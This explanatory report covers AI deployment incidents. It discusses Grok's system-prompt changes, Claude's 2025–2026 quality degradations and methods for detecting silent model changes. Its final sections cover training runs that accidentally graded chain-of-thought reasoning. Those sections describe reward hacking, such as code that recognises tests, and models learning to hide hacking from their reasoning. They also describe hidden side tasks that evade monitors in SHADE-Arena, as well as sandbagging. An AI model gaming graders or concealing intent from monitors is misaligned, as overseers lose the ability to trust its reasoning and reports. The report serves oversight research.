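Every conversation with the X bot includes its system prompt, so one sentence reaches all its users at once. Prompts are also harder to review by reading than code is. A programmer can often tell what a line of code will do by reading it, but the effect of a sentence in a prompt also depends on the model, the other sentences and whatever the user writes, so a reviewer who only reads it will miss some of its effects. An instruction about brevity, which seems even more harmless than one about being engaging, later caused trouble in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

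A proper review would require a second person's approval of the edit, regression tests of the complete prompt that include hostile threads, and release to a small share of users first. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from four community collections, recommends version records, regression tests and automatic checks for stale references and contradictory instructions. Such a check, run on the text that reached the model, might have detected that July's prompt contained old instructions alongside the new ones.

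Review slows urgent fixes, and OpenAI's Sunday patch would have been less useful if review had delayed it until Wednesday. But a company can let two people approve an emergency edit and finish testing it afterward. Reverting to a prompt that has already passed its tests should be even faster.

The 2025 changes went wrong in different ways, and ordinary review would not have stopped all of them.

| Change | Kind of failure | Check most likely to stop it |
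|---|---|---|
| February instruction | Unauthorized action, with no second person consulted | Mandatory approval |
| May 14 edit | Unauthorized action that bypassed an existing review | Technical controls that block unreviewed edits |
| July 4 weekend lines | Approved but bad instruction | Behavior tests that can block a release |
| July 7 update | Configuration error | Tests on the fully assembled prompt |

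The labels for February, May and July 7 are based on xAI's own account. The evidence that the weekend lines were approved is that xAI published them, they matched Musk's stated aims and the company never disowned them. The word "bad" is justified because Grok's new answer about political violence was wrong, if NPR is right that right-wing violence has been deadlier since at least 2001. Some will still object to the word, since xAI is entitled to build a less cautious chatbot and the line did call for substantiation. A reviewer who shared Musk's aims might well have approved the lines anyway, but a test with known answers could have shown the error.

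### How the May promises held up

Publishing the prompts informed people fairly well. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by Tuesday morning, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, had read the weekend's new lines and linked them to Grok's shift to the right. But xAI was already using the lines when it published them, and public comments could not stop them. The company removed the "politically incorrect" line only on the day of the antisemitic posts. Anyone who checked GitHub on Monday night for the restored block would not have found it, because the code added it separately.

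xAI may have technically kept its promise of mandatory review. According to xAI, nobody edited the prompt without permission in July, and the text reached the model through a code update, which a rule about editing prompts might not cover. xAI also said that it normally runs end-to-end tests before releasing changes, including tests of the bot's prompt against the range of personas found on X, but it did not say whether the July 7 update went through those tests. Either the tests missed the problem or the update skipped them, and each failure would need a different fix.

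Monitoring was the clearest disappointment. The update went live at 11 p.m., when a round-the-clock team should have been working, yet xAI says it first noticed the problem the next morning. Even if "morning" meant just before noon, more than three hours passed before the shutdown. The bot may have behaved tolerably overnight, and 16 hours is still much shorter than GPT-4o's four days. But xAI could have switched the bot off when it first praised Hitler and run its experiments afterward. xAI also honestly credits X users' feedback as "a significant help to monitoring", but it should not have to rely on users to detect such problems.

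Outsiders cannot see how well xAI's reviews have worked since, but DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it.

### Can anyone check that the published prompt is the one running?

After xAI's July statement, Willison searched the history of the company's published prompts for the line about telling it like it is and not being afraid to offend. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that the line had never appeared there. However, a different sentence from the same restored block, about not blindly deferring to mainstream authority or media, had been on GitHub in May. The missing line may be older than the repository, or the published prompts may have been incomplete. Willison urged xAI to update the repository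 automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. Then no one could forget to publish a change, but the repository still would not show text that other code adds later.

xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it published prompts across its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps but leaves out the descriptions of tools. *Configuration, Not Conscience* compared five of them with leaked versions, which were five to eight times as long.

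A simple way to check a published system prompt is to get the chatbot to repeat its prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) recovered a prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast that scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the official text. This is good evidence that the published prompt was broadly genuine, but it cannot rule out one added line.

Kröger and Barkett tried a statistical method that needs only the chatbot's answers. An auditor asks the same questions at two different times, collects several answers to each, and converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages each batch, measures how similar the two averages are, and then shuffles answers between the batches many times by computer. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something changed. The researchers compared Grok 4's published prompt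 with a version they had edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they matched.

These results are impressive, though they come from a single, fairly blatant edit. Even a typo in the prompt can trigger the test. At a 5% threshold, an auditor running it daily on an unchanged system would also get about 18 false alarms a year. Grok's access to live posts would probably add more, because its answers follow the news. The test detects change from a starting point, so it cannot show that the published prompt was in use at the start.

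Stronger proof needs the company's cooperation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any character does. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a system that signs a hash covering the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the answer together, which would let an auditor check whether the published prompt was part of the computation. Such a check depends on what the signature covers. *AEX* (2026), a simpler scheme for signing responses, explicitly does not prove the absence of hidden prompts. A signature on xAI's GitHub file would have stayed valid on the night of July 7 while the bot ran with extra instructions.

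*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies, including xAI and OpenAI, and found none that lets an outsider verify that the weights and system prompt in use are the ones the company evaluated. The paper proposes requiring companies to log and disclose every change to a system prompt within a fixed time. This rule would have applied to xAI's edits, but it might not have revealed the restored block before xAI knew about it.

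Even a verified prompt would explain only part of Grok's behavior. Later in July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to tell the model to rely on independent analysis, and shared the change on GitHub.

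Grok's answers changed again in 2026. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February with Grok 4.3 in July in conversations about abortion, and found that they differed in which users they answered and what they said. The study could not establish whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions. Nobody can rerun the February tests because Grok 3 is no longer available.

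## Changes around the model that degraded Claude in 2025 and 2026

The Grok incidents were easy to spot because the outputs, such as praise for Hitler, were so plainly wrong. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, got worse twice in ways that were much harder to pin down. In August and September 2025, three server faults degraded some of its answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made Claude reason less, forget its earlier reasoning or write too tersely. The model's weights were not at fault either time, and users complained for weeks in both cases before Anthropic found the causes.

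### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims to give users equally good answers from all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes how the company fell short of that aim.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (pieces of text) at once. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

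Engineers deployed a fix on September 4, and it reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16. It had not reached Amazon's cloud when the postmortem appeared, although misrouting there had peaked at only 0.18%. Exposure on Anthropic's own platforms therefore lasted between 30 days and six weeks, depending on when the fix arrived.

The second fault came from a configuration mistake on August 25, on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a Thai greeting might turn up in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers rolled the change back. Anthropic did not say what share of answers it corrupted.

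The third fault was in how Claude chose its next token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server discards the least likely ones and draws one of the rest at random. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes discarded the most likely token, because some steps in the calculation used more precise numbers than others. To take an invented example, one step might record the most likely token's probability as 0.4109 and another might round it to 0.4102. If the server then kept only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4109, it would discard the most likely one.

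The engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and rewrote the code in late August 2025. Believing the rewrite had fixed the root cause, they removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding, a latent condition in Reason's terms. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's behavior depended on how many requests a server processed together and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

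Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on September 4. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model too, as a precaution.

### How a 0.8% fault reaches many users

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and routing treats each request independently, someone who sends 50 requests has about a 33% chance of hitting the fault at least once (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). Fifty requests is not many for a programmer using Claude Code.

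Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so the requests were not independent. Once the wrong server had handled someone's request, the same server would probably handle their follow-ups. The table compares independent routing with the extreme case of stickiness, in which one server handles a whole conversation.

| How 50 requests are routed | Chance of at least one fault | Average faults per affected user |
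|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 33% | 1.2 |
| Five conversations of ten requests | 3.9% | 10 |
| One conversation of fifty requests | 0.8% | 50 |

The average user gets 0.4 faulty answers in every row, but stickiness concentrates them on fewer people, who each get many more. This makes complaints confusing because a few users report that Claude is broken while most of their colleagues see nothing wrong. The 30% figure for Claude Code reflects several weeks of use, many separate conversations and the higher rate after August 29, so nobody can derive it from the 0.8% alone.

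### Why Anthropic's checks missed the server faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks. Engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to a small "canary" group first. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August, when the reports had become frequent and persistent.

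Anthropic blamed noisy evaluations, which can hide a fault that affects few requests. If a fault cuts Claude's success rate from 80% to 40% on the requests it affects, and it affects 0.8% of them, the overall score falls to 79.7%. On a 500-question test, chance alone can move the score by about 3.5 points in either direction. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls to 73.6%. Engineers would probably notice that drop, but only if test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which further reduces a fault's effect on the score.

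Privacy rules, though sound, also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints showed no single cause. Even when complaints spiked on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change.

### Three product changes in 2026

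In 2026 the problems affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which developers' own programs use to call Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these dates and effects.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
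| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 | April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it answers or acts. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. After 34 days, Anthropic restored high effort as the default.

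Anthropic disclosed this decision, which turned out badly, and the tests had measured the loss in quality beforehand. The company's main failure was taking so long to act on the complaints. It also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "model" means the weights, but it won't reassure programmers whose tool was knowingly made slightly worse.

The second change was meant to save users money when they returned to old sessions. Claude's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for each edit, normally stays in the conversation. Anthropic also stores a temporary copy of the conversation so that its servers don't have to reprocess everything. That copy is gone after an hour of inactivity, so engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. The code instead deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept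 working with less and less record of why it had started. Each deletion also made the stored copy unusable, which Anthropic thinks is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, which was rather wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time, as xAI had done after the MechaHitler incident, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, although running enough evaluations will produce a drop by chance.

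### What the 2025 remedies fixed

After the server faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on production systems and better tools for investigating user reports. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These measures may well have helped with the servers. In 2026, Anthropic was able to confirm immediately that the API and the servers behind it were working.

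Claude Code has its own defaults, prompts and memory, which API tests do not cover. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Staff often used a different build from the public one, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

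The harm from the brevity instruction was probably hard to detect partly because it was small. If scores fell from, say, 80% to 77%, engineers would need about 2,900 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions. They would also need an evaluation on which brevity lowers scores, and their first set of evaluations apparently lacked one.

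In both years, Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing early reports from the normal variation in user feedback, and several overlapping faults looked like one vague decline. It started investigating in early March 2026 and published its findings on April 23. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem was constructive but had arrived about seven weeks after the first change. By then, according to Fortune (2026), some customers had canceled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

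Anthropic's new promises address what went wrong more directly. More staff will use the exact public build. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence, with a "soak period" in which engineers watch for problems before going further. Anthropic also tested Claude as a code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change to examine and did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

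### Laurenzo's 6,852 session files

The most detailed complaint came from outside the company. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The full text is on GitHub in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which describes it as produced by Claude. The complaint covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or changing a file).

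According to the analysis, Claude read 6.6 files per edit until February 12 and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. Between those periods, the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

Laurenzo argued that Claude had degraded because it was reasoning less, and that Anthropic had concealed this by hiding the reasoning from transcripts. The hiding began on March 5 and was complete by March 12. The analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature correlated with the reasoning's length at 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month.

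Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed the explanation in a reply on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much Claude reasoned. He pointed to two other changes. On February 9, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort level. He called the new default "a sweet spot" for most users.

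Cherny was probably right that hiding the reasoning did not shorten it. In the analysis, the estimated median length was about 560 characters just before the hiding began and 600 after it was complete. He also suggested that missing text had distorted the analysis, but this cannot explain the fall in February, when the transcripts still showed all the reasoning. The effort change in March came too late to explain that fall, which leaves adaptive thinking as the only cause he named that came early enough.

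The logs are also limited as evidence because the user's work changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one. Harder or less familiar tasks could account for some of the decline. The analysis also reports that a script for catching lazy behavior fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but someone wrote the script in response to that behavior, so the earlier zero is little evidence that the behavior was absent before then.

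Anthropic's postmortem confirmed part of Laurenzo's case. Quality had fallen in March, and Anthropic called the effort setting that Cherny had defended "the wrong tradeoff". The reasoning bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the brevity instruction came after the logs ended. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so the decline in February remains unexplained.

### Testing for silent changes from outside

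Laurenzo had unusually good records but no fixed set of tasks. An outsider can avoid the problem of a changing workload by sending the same prompts at different times. Kröger and Barkett applied one such test, a statistical comparison, to Grok.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers token by token. Suppose two answers from the old version match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the new version match at 13, and an old answer matches a new one at 10. The test statistic is 12 + 13 − 2 × 10 = 5. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether 5 is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups, as Kröger and Barkett did.

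The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included running a model at lower precision and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test was much weaker at detecting a small reduction in precision. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Claude's weights are not public, so an auditor would have to collect the reference answers from Anthropic while the service was working well.

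Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities the service returned for the first token of its answer. They tested how well methods ranked altered models above unaltered ones, using small open models with mostly subtle changes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146. They monitored 189 services for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but none of the companies they asked would confirm one. Only 23% of the services they could reach returned the necessary probabilities.

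*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output text. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. A tiny change to the model then makes one of them stop appearing. The method scored 0.9 at $2.20 a year. In 23 days it flagged lasting changes at 8 of 53 services, and one of these matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. It fails where a service hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor then cannot see the first token.

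Frequent testing creates false alarms. To limit these, the system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds up evidence over successive rounds and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. It caught four of five kinds of deliberate change in the next round, but took 18 rounds to catch the fifth, a small reduction in the randomness of the answers. It also flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Nothing suggests that the answers got worse after the switch.

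None of these tests can show why answers changed. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to make simple choices from short lists, 50 times for each of five prompts. An audit cost less than five cents, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the test distinguished the real model from substitutes more than 99.5% of the time. But changing the settings could also cause the test to flag the real model as a substitute. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested.

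The 2025 misrouting would have been hard for an auditor to detect because it affected only a fraction of requests. If a share *s* of answers comes from a faulty server, the average difference from normal shrinks to *s* times its full size. The statistic in *Model Equality Testing* is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *s*². At 16% misrouting it would be 2.6% of its value for a complete replacement, and at 0.8% it would be 0.0064%. *API-TAIL* (2026) suits such cases better because it counts individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. But it targets cheaper substitute models, and the misrouted answers still came from Sonnet 4, so they might not have been unlikely enough to stand out. Because of the sticky routing, an auditor would also have had to start a new conversation for every request or risk sending all of them to the same server.

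The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so tests of the API would not have found them. Even counting the words in Claude Code's answers might have revealed the brevity instruction. A tester could have found the reasoning bug only by giving Claude a long task, leaving it alone for more than an hour, and then asking it to continue.

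## Training runs that graded models' reasoning by mistake

Anthropic could end the faults that degraded Claude in 2025 and 2026 by reversing a change, because the model's weights were sound. A mistake during training is harder to undo because it affects the weights, and if nobody notices until the model is finished, the developer may have no clean version to go back to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all disclosed that they mistakenly let graders see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, during training.

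Safety reviewers read a model's reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. These training runs may have made that evidence less reliable by teaching the models to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. None of the companies has reported that users got worse answers because of the mistake.

### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

A model's reasoning often contains things that its final answer leaves out. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI searches the reasoning of its frontier models and the agents it uses internally for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and other misbehavior.

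Suppose a model asked to repair a program cheats in two attempts by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results, but its reasoning mentions the plan only in the first. A grader given only the code scores both attempts the same, say 0.9, so training favors neither style of reasoning. A grader also given the reasoning might lower the first attempt's score to 0.2. Training then makes silent cheating more likely than open cheating, and reviewers who later find fewer admissions may conclude that the model has become more honest.

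Penalizing a model for planning to cheat in its reasoning can teach it either to cheat less or to write about cheating less, and the developer doesn't control which it learns. Guan and colleagues therefore describe OpenAI's aim as avoiding "strong optimization pressure directly" on the chain of thought, which leaves room for some accidental pressure.

Reasoning can be useful evidence without being complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2×2=4" during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. They focus on monitorability, which is whether someone reading the reasoning can predict a particular property of the model's behavior. Monitorability can fail because the reasoning omits the relevant information or because the reader can't understand it.

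Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) expresses "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. Anthropic relies on a weaker claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. It expects that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the model's reasoning, the model isn't working through it in many sequential steps. Accidentally grading reasoning during training therefore matters more to OpenAI, which calls reading models' reasoning an important part of its safety strategy.

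### What a penalty did in Google's run

Google has published the clearest evidence that grading a model's reasoning can spoil it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This was a near miss, since the run was small and no production model came out of it.

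Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

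If the model hacked 100 times at the start, a 26% rise would mean 126 hacks at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the hacks it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%, which is much smaller than the 61% figure might suggest. The model may have used fewer hacking terms each time, or the measures may cover slightly different things. Either way, the fourfold rise in silent hacks is more worrying than the 61% figure.

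In a similar run at Google, after engineers had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning hacking in the run where it was applied. But that penalty targeted the same behavior the model stopped mentioning, and other graders that happen to see some reasoning may not do this. Google's run shows that direct pressure can have this effect, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI affected their models' reasoning.

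### Three mistakes at Anthropic

The earliest of Anthropic's three known cases concerns Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that some training pressure had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The report also disclosed "internal miscommunications about this topic", which became clear only after METR, an independent evaluator, asked questions. Anthropic credited METR's work with speeding up some changes in its own practices.

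In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) If this is right, Anthropic had not properly settled whether graders should see the reasoning, so its engineers had no firm rule to follow.

On December 5, 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In the two later cases, Anthropic therefore failed to follow its stated practice.

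Both incidents affected Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic reported the smaller one in that model's system card. According to Redwood Research, a technical error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks so few samples could still have affected the model's behavior because late training can be particularly influential.

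Anthropic disclosed the larger error on April 7, 2026, in its risk update on Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one complete attempt at a training task. It affected only graphical computer-use tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were both already on general release. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood later applied it to all three models.

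When Anthropic reported the small error in Opus 4.6's training, the same training also contained a much larger error, which Anthropic did not report for another two months. Either the people investigating the small error missed the large one, or nobody looked beyond the immediate bug. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point, at least to make sure that graders could not see the model's reasoning. That seems right, although Mythos Preview's training may already have been too far along to benefit.

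Before training, Anthropic checked its training environments (the tasks and the code that scores them) for ways to cheat and for mismatches between a task's instructions and what its scoring rewarded. The check found numerous problems, but Anthropic doesn't list exposed reasoning among the things it looked for. A check for those two problems could miss it, because an environment with a sensible task and a fair scoring rule can still pass the model's reasoning to the grader.

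### Did it change Claude?

Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It plausibly had little effect. In an office task, for example, the reward code may only check whether a spreadsheet contains the right number, so the score would be the same whatever the model wrote beforehand.

In some cases the graders included preference models, which are trained to predict which outputs people would like better. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an episode in which the reasoning included a plan to cut a corner. Anthropic has not published how often these models received the reasoning or how much it changed their scores, which would be the most useful numbers for judging the damage.

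Two of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview bear indirectly on the question. The model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which is good evidence that it wasn't hiding a code in its exact wording, at least in mathematics. Less reassuringly, in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a "modest but notable change" in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general than earlier models, so the rise may be unrelated to the error.

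The effects of such a mistake can also carry over to later models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also passed some of these transcripts through filters that could see the reasoning, so the reasoning helped determine which ones the new model learned from. Fixing the reward code does not remove habits a model has learned this way.

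While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in monitoring, evaluation and security. It concluded that the errors, including those in training, did not pose significant safety risks for a model of this capability, but that they reflected a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood Research largely agreed, noting that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend much on the model's reasoning. Redwood also said it did not consider these incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work.

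### What OpenAI found when it looked

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from training pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also graded its models' reasoning by mistake during training.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can see a model's reasoning, and used it to scan earlier training runs. The scan found that graders could see the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of episodes. These findings come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of the analysis and revised it in response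 to criticism.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have found this mistake. Redwood had recently praised the company for avoiding it, because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe bad intentions in their reasoning, and that remained true of the models people had studied. OpenAI deserves credit for searching its finished runs for the mistake anyway. The scan is also a better remedy than a reminder to engineers, because OpenAI can use it on every future training run. OpenAI has not made public whether it does so, or whether the scan has yet stopped a faulty run.

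OpenAI argued that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm, using three kinds of evidence.

It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect.

OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found it fairly constant. To calculate such a score, OpenAI may give a model the same problem 30 times as written and 30 times with a change, such as a hint, that encourages some behavior. A monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the behavior occurred. The basic score is the share of cases with the behavior in which the monitor detects it, multiplied by the share of cases without it in which the monitor reports its absence, so 90% and 80% would give 0.72. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain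 GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which graders deliberately scored the reasoning, to see how much of this scoring it takes to change what a model writes. Training with various amounts of it did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than the training of any released model.

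### What OpenAI's tests could miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The tests rule out a large and obvious effect, which had been plausible beforehand. Redwood estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

The remaining concern is weak pressure applied many times. OpenAI judged how much the reasoning affected graders by how often they disagreed. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't disagreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different prompts. Redwood thinks a small prompt change could plausibly alter 3% of decisions, in which case this comparison can't rule out that the reasoning altered another 1%.

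Redwood also described a scenario consistent with all of OpenAI's published results. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes the model only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same.

How plausible this is depends on how much training OpenAI did. In a hypothetical run of 10 million trajectories, the grader would see the reasoning in 150,000, and 150 of those would mention the goal. In a run ten times as large, 1,500 would. A model might not learn much from 150 penalties spread across a long run, but it could learn more from 1,500. OpenAI has not published the real number because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. Redwood considered this figure the most important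 missing fact.

Redwood multiplied 1.5% by 0.1% and got 0.00015, but the correct answer is 0.000015, or about one trajectory in 67,000. It then used the larger figure to argue that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the subject. The correct fraction is ten times smaller, which weakens the argument. The argument may still hold, but only OpenAI can confirm that.

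The monitorability score has a related limitation. An earlier version of it seemed to fall late in one of OpenAI's frontier training runs, on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to noise. By then the model was hardly sandbagging, so the monitor was left with mostly ordinary mistakes to explain. OpenAI now leaves out results when too few problems show a real effect. This is statistically sound, but it makes the score a poor measure of very rare behavior, including the rare admissions that Redwood is worried about.

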